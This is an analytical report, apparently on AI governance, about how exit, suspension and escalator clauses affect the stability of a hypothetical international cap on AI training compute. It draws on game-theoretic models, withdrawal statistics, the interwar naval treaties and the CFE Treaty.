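If one of four parties leaves, the remaining three would each lose 1 a year by keeping the cap, so they would drop it. A state thinking of leaving can predict this, so it stays and gets 2 a year instead of nothing. If one of five parties leaves, the remaining four still gain 2 each a year by keeping the cap. They may threaten to dissolve the accord if the fifth state leaves, but it has no reason to believe them, because they would lose those gains by carrying out the threat. It therefore leaves and gets 12 a year instead of 5.

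A party is critical if its exit would leave the others worse off staying in the treaty than leaving it. Every state is critical in the four-state accord, but none is in the five-state accord. Adding a fifth member raises what each state gains from full compliance, but it also removes the threat that kept them all in, which was that if one left, the others would leave too.

The discount factor matters less if a state leaves openly. Suppose it gives six months' notice and the other three can stop observing the cap on the day it leaves. It then never gets a year in which only the others observe the cap, so it chooses between 2 a year if it stays and nothing if it leaves. A state that cheats in secret gets 9 a year until the others find out. If its yearly δ is 0.9 and the others would need two years to find out, the threat of collapse still deters it, because 0.9 squared is 0.81, just above the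 required 0.78. If they would need three years, the figure drops to 0.73 and the state does better by cheating.

### Stable coalitions and believable punishments

In the 1990s, economists studying environmental treaties reached the same conclusion in a more general form. Scott Barrett, and separately Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco, looked for stable coalitions, meaning groups that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. With b = 3 and c = 10, a stable coalition has four members. A member that left would make the group collapse and lose its own payoff of 2. An outsider already gets 12 from the four members' restraint and would get only 5 if it joined.

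In this model, a stable coalition has four members however many states could join. Suppose twenty could join the cap. If all of them did, each would gain 50 a year, for a total of 1,000. With only four members, each member would gain 2 and each of the sixteen outsiders 12, for a total of 200, a fifth of what was possible. In more elaborate versions of the model, Barrett found that a stable treaty can have many members, but mainly when cooperation adds little to what states would have done anyway.

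Barrett also asked whether the punishers would be tempted to renegotiate instead of punishing. Permanently ending an accord is an extreme punishment, and governments that had lost a valuable treaty would presumably try to revive it. A milder punishment would let the defector back in if it first restrained itself for one year while the others did not have to. After that, everyone would comply again.

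With four parties, each of the three punishers gets 3 in the punishment year, from the defector's restraint. If they forgave the defector at once and went back to full compliance, each would get only 2, so they have no reason to renegotiate and a defector can expect to be punished. With five parties, each punisher still gets 3 by punishing but would get 5 by forgiving, so a defector can expect them to be tempted to forgive it.

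With five parties, it might work to release only some of the remaining states. Suppose three of them are released from the cap for the year, while the fourth keeps to it alongside the returning defector. The three would each get 6, compared with 5 if they forgave the defector, but the fourth would lose 4 that year. The accord would have to name that fourth state in advance or set a rule for choosing it, and it isn't obvious why any government would agree to take a loss to punish another state's violation.

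### Participation thresholds

Drafters can also try to make the accord depend on every member by setting a participation threshold, which is the number or kind of parties a treaty needs before it binds anyone. If the cap applies only while all five states are in the accord, a state that leaves gets nothing instead of 12, so it does better to stay and get 5.

Rules of this kind are especially common in environmental treaties on shared resources such as the atmosphere, where the temptation to free-ride is strong. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* examines why governments that expect to be tempted would accept such limits. It uses a three-stage game in which the states' own choices determine both the threshold and the number of members. A threshold is attractive in such a game because, if too few states join, no state restrains itself, and a state that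 stays out has nothing to free-ride on.

A threshold may also help governments that are willing to cooperate but don't know whether enough others are. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) argues that minimum participation rules make ratification easier under this kind of uncertainty. A cautious government can ratify early, because it won't have to give up any training runs until enough others have ratified too.

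A threshold that covers only entry reassures a state that is deciding whether to join, but it gives that state no reason to stay once the accord is in force. Under Article 55, the accord would remain in force even if membership fell below the threshold, so drafters who want the threshold to discourage exit have to say so in the text. The naval treaties between the world wars went furthest in this direction by letting one party's notice end the treaty for all.

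Even a threshold for staying is only as credible as the parties' willingness to let the accord lapse. If the fifth state leaves and the cap lapses, the other four can gain 2 each by signing a new agreement, and the fifth can foresee this. The drafters could make a replacement slow and awkward, for instance by requiring new ratifications, but they can't stop four governments from agreeing to one.

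### Unequal states and shared vulnerability

The worked example assumes that the states are all alike and that the benefits of their restraint simply add together. Neither assumption fits an AI accord very well.

Suppose one of the five states is much more capable than the rest, so its restraint is worth 9 to every state, while each smaller state's restraint is worth 2. Each state still gives up 10 by restraining itself. If all five comply, each gains 7. If the large state leaves, the four small ones would lose 2 each by continuing, so they stop. If a small state leaves, the others still gain 5 each and carry on, and the leaver gets 15. Only the large state is therefore a critical party. Since a few states control most of the world's advanced computing power, an AI accord would probably resemble this case more than the one with five equal states.

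Such an accord should treat a small state's departure differently from the large state's. If any departure released all the parties, a small state's exit would end a cap that was still worth having. Under a clause that released nobody, the small states would stay bound after the large one left, even though the accord would then make them worse off.

The second assumption fails if one defector can cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint. Suppose each of the five states gets 15 if all of them comply and nothing otherwise, because a single reckless training run is enough to cause a disaster. After one defection, the other four would be giving up 10 a year and getting nothing back. They would stop complying, so their threat to do so is believable whether there are five parties or fifty. The defector would also lose its own net gain of 5, so it has a reason to stay unless it expects to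 gain more than that by building the forbidden system first.

The weakness of such a treaty is that every additional party could bring it down. If each party has a 2 per cent chance per year of leaving for domestic reasons that no treaty can influence, the chance that all of them stay for the year is about 90 per cent with five parties and 67 per cent with twenty.

Rivalry can discourage a state from leaving, but it can also make the accord collapse if one does. In the original example with five equal states, the four remaining parties gain 2 each by continuing after an exit, but the leaver gets 12, a lead of 10 over each of them. If they treat a rival's lead as a loss equal to more than a fifth of its size, they would rather end the cap than keep it. Their threat to dissolve the accord then becomes believable, which gives the fifth state a reason to stay. If it leaves anyway, the other four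 end the cap, even though everyone would have been safer if they had kept it.

### What happened after past exits

Statistical studies of exit cover treaties and organisations on subjects from coffee to policing, few of which resemble a compute cap. The studies can still show whether the remaining parties punish a state that leaves, and whether they tend to leave too.

Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* examines whether the remaining parties cooperate less with a state after it leaves a treaty. It uses data from the United Nations' register on 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010. States left these treaties unilaterally 572 times, with the other parties still bound. Schmidt studied the 222 cases in which a treaty lost a party this way for the first time. For each exit, Schmidt matched the remaining parties with similar states outside the treaty and compared how often each group ratified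 other treaties that the departing state had already joined.

Over the seven years after an exit, the remaining parties ratified 7.9 per cent fewer of these treaties relative to the outsiders. For a typical treaty with 25 members, this means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. The outsiders also knew about the exit but did not change their behaviour, which counts against the idea that a state gains a general reputation for unreliability when it leaves a treaty. Leaving seems to damage the state's relations mainly with the remaining parties.

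To test whether exits were only a symptom of already worsening relations, Schmidt treated each exit as if it had happened two years earlier, and found no drop in cooperation before the actual exit. Cooperation on other subjects fell only after exits from economic and security treaties.

An AI accord would be a security treaty at least in part, but only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties. The register also tends to omit states that stop complying without sending a notice. The penalty for leaving is mild, as former partners sign somewhat fewer treaties with the state that left. That is unlikely to deter a government that expects a decisive economic or military lead from a bigger AI system.

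The record on whether exits spread is fairly reassuring. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) counted 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. Most involved one state with a particular complaint about one organisation, and about half of the states that left later returned. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe withdrawal mainly as a bargaining move by governments whose preferences have drifted away from the other members' or whose power is declining. About 90 per cent of threats to withdraw did not lead to withdrawal.

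When an economically or politically powerful state leaves, however, other states are more likely to leave as well. Much can then depend on the remaining members, as the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) shows. UNIDO lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996. It cut staff and restructured, and the United Kingdom and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms. The United Kingdom did leave in 2012, and eight other states followed over the next five years. The British exit may have prompted theirs, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that such clusters can also occur because several governments share a grievance.

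In an earlier paper, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), the same two scholars examined whether exits shorten an organisation's life. Of the 532 organisations they followed from 1909 to 2014, 136 died, meaning they fell below three members, closed their secretariat or went ten years without a full meeting. They estimated how an exit in one year affected the risk of death in the next, allowing for the organisation's size, region and subject and for the two world wars.

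On average, neither a single state's exit nor the departure of several states together had a measurable effect, although the margin of error for joint departures was wide. Both results are consistent with most members of most organisations not being critical parties.

By contrast, losing a founding member multiplied an organisation's risk of ending in the following year by about five, by their estimate. A founder may leave an organisation that is already failing, so this doesn't show that the exit causes the end. The United States and Brazil, both founding members of the International Tin Council, declined to sign its renewed agreement in 1982. By then demand for tin was falling, and producers outside the council were adding to the supply. The council could no longer hold up the price and ended in 1990.

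Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also report that organisations were less likely to die after an economically powerful state left. They suggest that such an exit may push the remaining members to reform the organisation or bring them closer together. The estimate is hard to take at face value because it implies almost no risk of death, which usually happens in this kind of analysis when no organisation in the sample died in the year after such an exit. Of the 51 organisations that lost an economically powerful member, five eventually died.

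One of those five was the International Bauxite Association, a group of states that produced aluminium ore. Australia, which mined 30 per cent of the world's supply, announced its exit in 1991. Several other important members left too, money ran short, and the association dissolved. An association of producers loses much of its purpose without its largest producer, so Australia was close to being a critical party in the sense used above.

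All these figures measure only whether an organisation still exists, which is a low standard for an arms control treaty. A secretariat can keep holding meetings for years after its members have stopped observing the limits it was set up to oversee.

### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement on climate change, adopted in 2015, is an example of states staying in a treaty after a powerful party left. The United States announced in 2017 that it would leave, did so in November 2020 and rejoined in February 2021. It gave notice again in January 2025, and its second exit took effect a year later. No other party followed it the first time. According to Schmidt, the chair of the group of least developed countries called the American decision a betrayal, and other parties responded by reaffirming their own commitments.

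The model predicts this for a large group without a critical party. The agreement has more than 190 parties, and when one state stops cutting emissions, the others still benefit from one another's cuts.

But staying in the Paris Agreement requires very little of governments. Each sets its own target, and the target isn't legally binding. If *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* is right that the agreement has had no distinguishable effect on emissions, most parties have given up nothing they could regain by leaving. A compute cap would set the same fixed limit for everyone on something that several governments badly want. The parties' continued membership in the Paris Agreement is therefore weak evidence that states would stay under a cap after a major power left.

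## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1938

Battleships are a closer parallel to large AI training runs than carbon emissions are, because the major powers set fixed limits on battleships when several governments badly wanted more. In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the size and total tonnage of their largest warships. If any country gave notice to terminate it, the treaty ended for all five. At least one proposal for an AI accord uses this treaty as a precedent.

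### The limits

The treaty mainly concerned capital ships, meaning battleships and other warships, except aircraft carriers, that exceeded 10,000 tons or had guns with a calibre above 8 inches. The table's totals come from *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States, an official collection of diplomatic papers.

| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
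|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The powers also agreed, with a few exceptions, not to start building new capital ships for ten years. The United States, Britain and Japan had to scrap every capital ship, finished or unfinished, that the treaty did not expressly let them keep. The treaty took effect in August 1923, once all five powers had ratified it.

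Japan accepted a battle fleet three-fifths the size of the American one. Its chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the treaty would also shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat in the Pacific, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. In Article XIX, the United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands.

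Each power had to tell the others when it began and finished a replacement ship, and give the ship's displacement and main dimensions. The treaty provided for no inspections. It also set no limit on the total tonnage of smaller warships. France and Japan exploited gaps of this kind in the 1920s to make up for their smaller battle fleets, according to Pen & Sword's description of *Warships After London*.

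### The exit articles

Under Article XXI, a power that thought changed circumstances had materially affected its naval security could call the others to a conference. They could amend the treaty only by mutual agreement, so a dissatisfied power could not use the article to release itself from the treaty.

Under Article XXII, a power at war could give notice and suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended if it judged that the war affected its naval security. The others then had to consult about temporary changes to the treaty among themselves. If they could not agree, any of them could also give notice and suspend its obligations until the fighting ended.

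Under Article XXIII, no power could withdraw permanently and leave the others bound. The treaty was to run until at least 31 December 1936. It would end on that date if a power gave notice by the end of 1934, and otherwise two years after a power gave notice. In both cases it would end "as regards all the Contracting Powers", and all of them had to meet in conference within a year of the notice.

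The treaty had no article on violations. A power that caught another building an illegal battleship would have had to either rely on the general law of treaties, which was less settled then than now, or give notice of withdrawal and wait for it to take effect.

### Japan's notice

By 1934 the Japanese government wanted to get rid of the ratios. It held talks with the United States and Britain in London that autumn, but it was widely expected to end the treaty. Norman Davis, the head of the American delegation, wrote in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* that this expectation had changed the scope of the talks. The talks adjourned on 19 December without an agreement.

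Ten days later Japan gave notice in Washington, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty on the earliest possible date. In his covering note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio system and to abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels", and that it could not accept the treaty continuing. Japan had asked the other powers to join it in giving notice, but none would. Saito added that Japan had no intention of enlarging its navy and hoped for a new agreement.

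The American response was mild. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934), Hull expressed regret but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. He rejected Japan's demand for equal fleets, arguing that countries with different defensive needs require different fleets to be equally secure. Privately, Davis had advised against punishing Japan for "something she has a legal right to do". He contrasted the notice with Japan's violation of the Nine-Power Treaty on China, which he considered illegal. Because Japan's exit was lawful, the remaining parties had no breach to respond to.

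### What the notice period achieved

The limits stayed in force for two more years, during which the other powers negotiated a replacement. The conference that Article XXIII required opened in London on 9 December 1935, just inside the one-year deadline, and lasted until the following March, according to the Office of the Historian's *London Naval Conference, 1935*. Japan withdrew from the conference, but the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty on 25 March 1936, nine months before the old limits expired.

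The Washington treaty ended for all five powers on 31 December 1936. Japan's complaint had been about the ratios, but the promise not to fortify Pacific islands ended too. Britain and Japan wanted to keep that promise, and the United States declined to join them in renewing it. In a telegram published by the Office of the Historian, the United States cited Japan's notice of termination, withdrawal from the conference and refusal to join the 1936 treaty. It also said that conditions in the Far East were too unsettled to fix one part of the arrangement and leave the rest open.

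### The first escalator clause

The five powers had already tried a more limited form of release in a second treaty, signed in London in April 1930. Part III of that treaty limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but only the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan accepted it. France and Italy could still build as many of these ships as they liked, and a large French or Italian programme could have made it dangerous for Britain to keep to its limits.

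Article 21 addressed this problem with an escalator clause, which lets parties exceed a limit in response to another state's building without ending the treaty. If one of the three parties to Part III thought that new construction by a state outside Part III had materially affected its security, it could tell the other two how much more tonnage it needed and why. It could then build that amount, and the other two could each make a proportionate increase in the same category. The text is on NavWeaps, a naval history website, under the title *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

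For example, the destroyer limits were 150,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 105,500 for Japan. If Britain had added 15,000 tons, or 10 per cent, in response to French building, the United States could have added 15,000 and Japan 10,550. The ratio among the three would have stayed the same, and the limits on cruisers and submarines would not have changed.

The first increase needed no approval. In December 1936 Japan invoked the clause to keep more submarines than its limit of 52,700 tons allowed. In an informal statement published by the Office of the Historian, the American government accepted that Japan was the "sole judge" of its own security needs. The United States and Britain also kept extra tonnage that year, according to the documents in the Office of the Historian's *Retention of naval tonnage*. All three were thus still using the treaty's procedures two weeks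 before its limits lapsed, even though Japan had given notice two years earlier.

### The escalator clauses of 1936

The replacement treaty limited individual ships but not the total tonnage of each fleet, so the ratios disappeared. It kept the 35,000-ton limit on capital ships and lowered their maximum gun calibre from 16 inches to 14 (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). Each party had to announce its building programme every year and give details of each ship at least four months before laying its keel. The treaty was to run until the end of 1942, and it had no general withdrawal clause.

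The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 had several provisions for releasing parties from its limits. The 14-inch gun limit would revert to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty failed to accept it by 1 April 1937. One refusal was enough, without any vote or finding. Another clause let a party build larger cruisers if another state's cruiser construction threatened its security.

Article 25 applied if a state outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a capital ship, aircraft carrier or submarine that exceeded the treaty's limits. A party that wanted to respond had to tell the others exactly how far it meant to depart from the limits and why. All the parties then had to consult and try to keep the departures to a minimum. After three months, each party could depart from the limits unless they had agreed otherwise.

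This clause was looser than the one of 1930. A party could depart from the limits as far as it considered necessary, and the others did not have to keep their own increases in proportion. The only check was agreement during the three months. The clause also covered only ships built by states outside the treaty, so a party that itself exceeded the limits would have been in breach.

Article 26 covered other changes of circumstances. It used the same three-month procedure, but as worded it allowed a party to depart only from its announced building programme for the year, not from the limits on individual ships.

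### From 14-inch to 16-inch guns

In January 1937 Britain asked Japan to accept the 14-inch limit. According to a telegram published by the Office of the Historian, the British ambassador was also to ask Japan not to do anything that would make other powers invoke the escalator clause and so bring down the treaty system. Japan replied that it opposed limiting the quality of ships without also limiting their quantity, as Hull reported in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)* (1937). A navy that expects to have fewer ships than its rivals may well want each ship to carry bigger guns.

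The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told the British Parliament that Japan had formally refused on 27 March (Hansard, 1937). The maximum gun calibre for the treaty's parties therefore went back to 16 inches. The United States tried once more that summer to save the lower limit. The Otago Daily Times' *Gun Calibres* (1937) reported from Tokyo that Japan would refuse again, and that its navy was unwilling to give up "the advantages of liberty and secrecy".

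### From 35,000 to 45,000 tons

The loss of information soon mattered as much as the loss of the limits. In June 1937 Duff Cooper, the minister responsible for the British navy, told Parliament that Britain and Japan no longer exchanged information on naval construction because the old treaties had lapsed and Japan was not a party to the new one. As a result, he said, his government did not know what battleships Japan intended to build (Hansard).

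By early 1938 the new Japanese ships were rumoured to be 43,000 tons. On 5 February the United States, Britain and France asked Japan about its plans. They warned that, without explicit assurances from Japan, they would have to regard the reports as authentic, according to a chronology on ibiblio, an online archive. A week later Japan declined to give the information or the assurances.

The three governments could not prove the reports. Hull admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938) that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that any country outside the treaty had authorised or built a ship above the limits. Relying on Article 25 was therefore open to serious objection. He thought Article 26 was a safer legal basis because Japan's silence itself affected American security. But Article 26 would have needed a generous reading to cover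 bigger ships and guns.

France was the most reluctant. The American diplomat Herschel Johnson described a meeting in London in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*. The French representative there said his government had been unable to establish that Japan was building such ships, and he warned of grave consequences for France if it had to build ships of more than 35,000 tons. He hoped most of the limits would survive, both among the treaty's parties and for Germany and the Soviet Union, which had accepted similar limits in separate agreements with Britain.

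The same meeting also covered how Japan could stop the increase. The Japanese ambassador had asked which assurances would be enough. The Foreign Office wanted a statement that Japan had not built, was not building and did not presently intend to build ships above the limits. It also wanted figures for the maximum tonnage and calibre, and advance notice of any change. The British offered to send Japan similar information in return and not to publish the figures, but nothing came of it.

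Hull eventually gave way on the choice of article. In his next instruction, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he proposed that the three governments say Japan's refusal left them no choice but to accept the reports. He added that the United States might act alone if the talks dragged on, and that it did not intend to agree to any new upper limit.

Britain and the United States invoked the escalator clause on 1 April 1938, according to The China Mail's *Bigger Battleships* (1938). Britain wanted only larger ships, while the United States reserved the right to larger guns as well. On 30 June, at the end of the three months, they and France signed a protocol that raised the maximum battleship size to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. According to Hansard (1938), Cooper told Parliament that Britain had wanted a lower tonnage, but this was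 the lowest the parties could agree on. Britain would keep to 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped the other European navies would do the same.

The consultation got the United States to accept a limit on size, which it had at first refused, and to give up its demand for bigger guns. But a quarrel over Japanese ships also loosened the limits in Europe. Germany signed a matching protocol with Britain on the same day, so German ships, which France had most reason to fear, could now be larger too. War broke out in Europe fourteen months later, before anyone could learn whether the new limit would last.

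### Weak verification

Japan had begun building the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937. It displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. The parties had raised their limit to slightly above the rumoured size of the Japanese ships, but well below the real size.

An escalator clause is supposed to let the parties respond in proportion to an outsider's excess, which they can't do without knowing how large it is. In this case the parties also couldn't show that the condition for using Article 25 had been met, so they treated Japan's refusal to disclose its plans as evidence that it was exceeding the limits. They guessed correctly, but a government may refuse for other reasons, so the same argument could have served as a pretext against a state that was staying within the limits.

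Drafters could address this by making a refusal to share information a ground for escalation in its own right, so that the parties would not have to pretend to know what the other state was building. An accord that capped compute, for instance, could allow a small, temporary increase in the cap if a state outside the accord built a very large data centre and would not say what it was for. The parties would still have to guess how large the increase should be.

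The Washington treaty's lack of inspections probably did less harm while Japan was a party. Battleships took years to build and were hard to conceal, so the other parties could at least count them. Displacement and gun calibre were easier to hide. The 1936 treaty dropped the limits on total tonnage and kept the limits on individual ships, which were harder to check from outside.

### Did ending the treaty for everyone help to preserve it?

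Article XXIII may have discouraged exit. If Japan gave notice, the United States and Britain, which together were allowed more than three times its tonnage, would also be free to build. In the model of identical states, the remaining parties' threat to dissolve an accord is often not believable, but Article XXIII released them automatically, so a party could not leave in the hope that the others would stay bound. Katō's reason for accepting the treaty fits this account, since Japan gained from the limit on the American fleet and would lose that limit by leaving.

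No power gave notice for almost thirteen years after signing. Notice by one power would end the treaty for all of them, but not before December 1936, so notice in 1925 would have had the same effect as notice in December 1934. The long wait is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the threat of collapse kept the powers in the treaty, because the fixed term explains the treaty's duration at least as well.

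The threat also works only on a government that prefers the treaty to no treaty, and by 1934 Japan did not. It objected to the ratios themselves, so ending everyone's limits was close to what it wanted, and Article XXIII let it do so with a single notice. The other four powers refused to join the notice, yet their limits ended too. This supports the view that the clause gave the least satisfied power control over everyone's limits. But Japan controlled only whether the limits continued, and it could not make the others accept equal fleets, which they never did.

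The clause's effect on the other four parties depends on what they would have done without it. If Japan alone had left, the United States and Britain would probably have given notice too, rather than keep to 525,000 tons each while Japan built without limits. The escalator clauses they wanted in 1936 show how unwilling they were to stay bound when a rival was not. France and Italy had less reason to react to Japan and might have kept their limits towards each other for longer, although German rearmament would have strained those limits too.

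There is little evidence that the clause deterred withdrawal, and it did some harm, though probably not much. A narrower clause could have let any power leave on the same date as Japan if it gave notice within, say, three months of Japan's notice. The United States and Britain could then have avoided being bound while Japan was free, and France and Italy could have decided for themselves whether to stay. The drawback is that a state thinking of leaving could again hope that some of the others would stay bound.

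## Conventional forces and Open Skies in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe of 1990 (the CFE Treaty) and the Treaty on Open Skies of 1992, both from the end of the Cold War, gave their parties wide rights to observe one another's forces. A state that left either treaty ended only its own obligations. Under the Washington naval treaty, by contrast, the five powers could not inspect one another's shipyards, and a single notice ended the treaty for all of them. Russia has since left both European treaties, and the United States has left Open Skies.

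### Limits, data and inspections

Sixteen NATO states and the six members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) in November 1990. The Pact dissolved soon afterwards. The treaty came into force two years after it was signed and had 30 parties once the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia had broken up. The signatories wanted to make a surprise attack or a large offensive in Europe impossible, so they limited the heavy weapons an attacker would need. The totals below, which are the same for each group of states, come from the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993).

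| Equipment | Limit for each group | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 13,600 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 4,000 |

These limits covered equipment between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Lower limits applied in zones within that area, so neither group could mass its whole allowance near the old front line. By the mid-1990s the parties had destroyed some 60,000 heavy weapons, according to the German Federal Foreign Office.

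Each party had to send the others data on its equipment and accept a quota of inspections. Allies could not inspect one another to evade the system. Russia alone hosted about 50 inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association. Compliance disputes went to a Joint Consultative Group, which decided by consensus, so a party accused of a violation could block any finding against it.

### Two grounds for leaving

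Under Article XIX, a party could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. It had to describe those events and give at least 150 days' notice. A conference of the parties had to open within 21 days of the notice.

The article also let a party withdraw if another party built up enough weapons outside the treaty's limits to pose an obvious threat to the balance of forces. For instance, a state that stationed thousands of extra tanks just east of the Urals would have violated no limit, but its neighbours could have withdrawn in response. This special right added little in law, because each party already judged for itself whether events were extraordinary, but it settled in advance that a lawful build-up could be a good reason to leave.

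This right covered only build-ups by other parties, while the naval escalator clause of 1936 covered only ships built by states outside the treaty. A compute cap would need to deal with both cases, since a party might accumulate chips in ways the cap doesn't restrict, and a state outside the accord might accumulate them without any restriction.

### Russia's suspension in 2007

The limits soon stopped matching the alliances, because when former Warsaw Pact members joined NATO, their tanks still counted towards the eastern group's total. In 1999 the parties signed an adapted treaty to fix this, but the NATO states did not ratify it because Russia still had troops in Moldova and Georgia, as the Arms Control Association recounts. Russia complained that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia were under no limits.

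On 14 July 2007, President Vladimir Putin signed a decree suspending Russia's participation in the CFE Treaty (Hollis, 2007, *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation*). The suspension took effect on 12 December, and Russia skipped the data exchange due that week. It volunteered a separate report on its forces, with less precise information about its weapons and their locations.

The CFE Treaty had a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension. In July 2008 Russia answered the objection that it therefore could not suspend the treaty. It did so in a note to the Netherlands, which keeps the treaty's official records and publishes such notes in the Dutch Treaty Database under *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. Russia argued that the right to withdraw includes the lesser right to suspend, so a state that may leave a treaty for good because of extraordinary events may also stop performing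 it for a time, on the same grounds and after the same notice.

Under the general rules, a right to withdraw from a treaty is a poor argument for a right to suspend it. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* lists the Vienna Convention's grounds for suspension, and a right to withdraw is not among them. Russia replied that custom still governs questions the convention leaves open, but the convention already covers when a party may suspend a treaty.

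A state that withdraws from a treaty loses its benefits along with its duties, but a state that only suspends its participation can keep the benefits. After its suspension, Russia stopped supplying data but remained a party, so the others still owed it their data and had to admit its inspectors. It also kept its veto in the Joint Consultative Group, whose meetings it attended until 2015, when it announced that it would stop, according to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia's withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023).

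Six parties formally objected to Russia's suspension of the treaty and so avoided appearing to accept it. The United States said that Russia's obligations remained in force and that neither the treaty nor customary international law justified the suspension. Britain and Türkiye reserved the right to treat the suspension as a material breach.

### Suspending towards Russia alone

The other parties kept meeting their obligations to Russia for nearly four years. On 22 November 2011 the United States announced that it would stop meeting certain obligations, including accepting Russian inspections of its bases (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Suspends CFE Treaty Implementation*). The Dutch Treaty Database's list of depositary communications includes statements to this effect from 16 NATO states that day. Georgia said a week later that it would do the same, and Moldova followed in December.

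The states whose notes give details stopped sending Russia their annual data and notifications, and stopped accepting its inspectors. They promised to keep meeting all their obligations to the other parties, and Britain and the United States said expressly that these included the limits on weapons.

As in the five-state accord, each government could withhold data and inspections from Russia alone. If it exceeded a weapons limit, however, it could not confine the effect to Russia, because extra tanks in Europe would have worried every other party too.

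The measures taken in 2011 fit the rules on countermeasures better than those on suspension for breach. Suspension under Article 60 would normally have required notice and a three-month wait, but the measures took effect on the day the governments announced them. They were to last only as long as Russia did not comply. Britain said it hoped they would encourage Russia to return to its obligations, and in 2023 the United States called its past responses "lawful countermeasures".

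The allies still intended to tell Russia voluntarily about significant changes to their forces in Europe, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *US, NATO Acknowledge Russian Kill of CFE Treaty*. This reduced the pressure on Russia, but also the risk of a dangerous misunderstanding.

The measures placed little burden on the complying states and left the treaty intact among them, but they did not bring Russia back. Russia had already stopped admitting inspectors and supplying data under the treaty, and it evidently preferred losing the other side's data to resuming.

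### Russia's withdrawal in 2023

Russia gave notice of withdrawal from the CFE Treaty on 9 June 2023 and ceased to be a party on 7 November. It listed several extraordinary events: NATO's expansion without any change to the two groups in the treaty, the failure to ratify the adapted treaty, and transfers of arms by other parties. It called Finland's entry into NATO the last straw. Finland was not a party to the CFE Treaty, so its forces could not have triggered the special right to withdraw.

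A senior American official told the Arms Control Association that Russia's arguments were not credible (Arms Control Association's *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty*). This made no legal difference, because Article XIX let Russia decide for itself whether it had grounds to withdraw. Five months later, the United States accepted in its own note that the withdrawal was consistent with Article XIX.

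On the day Russia left, NATO announced that its members in the treaty intended to suspend the treaty, because it "would be unsustainable" for them to comply while Russia did not. This time they suspended all their obligations towards every other party. All 22 NATO states in the treaty sent notes to the depositary over the next eight months. The United States' suspension took effect on 7 December, as *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension* (Sullivan, 2023) had announced.

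Each of these governments could have withdrawn under Article XIX instead. If they had given notice in June, soon after Russia did, their obligations would have ended soon after Russia's, and nobody could have questioned their right to leave. They preferred suspension because it kept open the possibility of return. The allies took more than six months to agree on a common position, and a lack of consensus may also have ruled out withdrawal, according to Just Security's *The CFE Treaty's Demise and the OSCE*. Türkiye stressed that its suspension was reversible and that Europe still needed the treaty's basic principles.

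### Did Article 62 justify the suspensions?

Most of the notes rely on a fundamental change of circumstances, and many cite Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. The United States and Italy give the fullest argument in their notes, claiming that Russia's withdrawal and its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 together radically transformed the remaining obligations.

The claim that Russia's membership was an essential basis of the treaty is hard to dispute. The United States said the signatories would have found it "inconceivable" to limit their own forces without limiting Russia's. Under the model of participation, Russia was a critical party.

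The treaty's withdrawal clause makes it harder to show that nobody foresaw the change, which is presumably why most governments also relied on the war. Portugal mentioned the war but treated the withdrawal alone as the fundamental change, which makes its case weaker. Relying on the war does not fully solve the problem, because the states had signed the treaty to prevent large-scale attacks in Europe and must have thought one possible. They could reply that foreseeing the general danger is different from foreseeing that one party would invade another on this scale.

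The extent of the obligations had hardly changed either, because the limits on tanks were the same after Russia left. Germany argued that its duties had nevertheless become largely unilateral and had lost "their most substantial reward". This describes the problem well, but it concerns what Germany got in return more than what it had to do.

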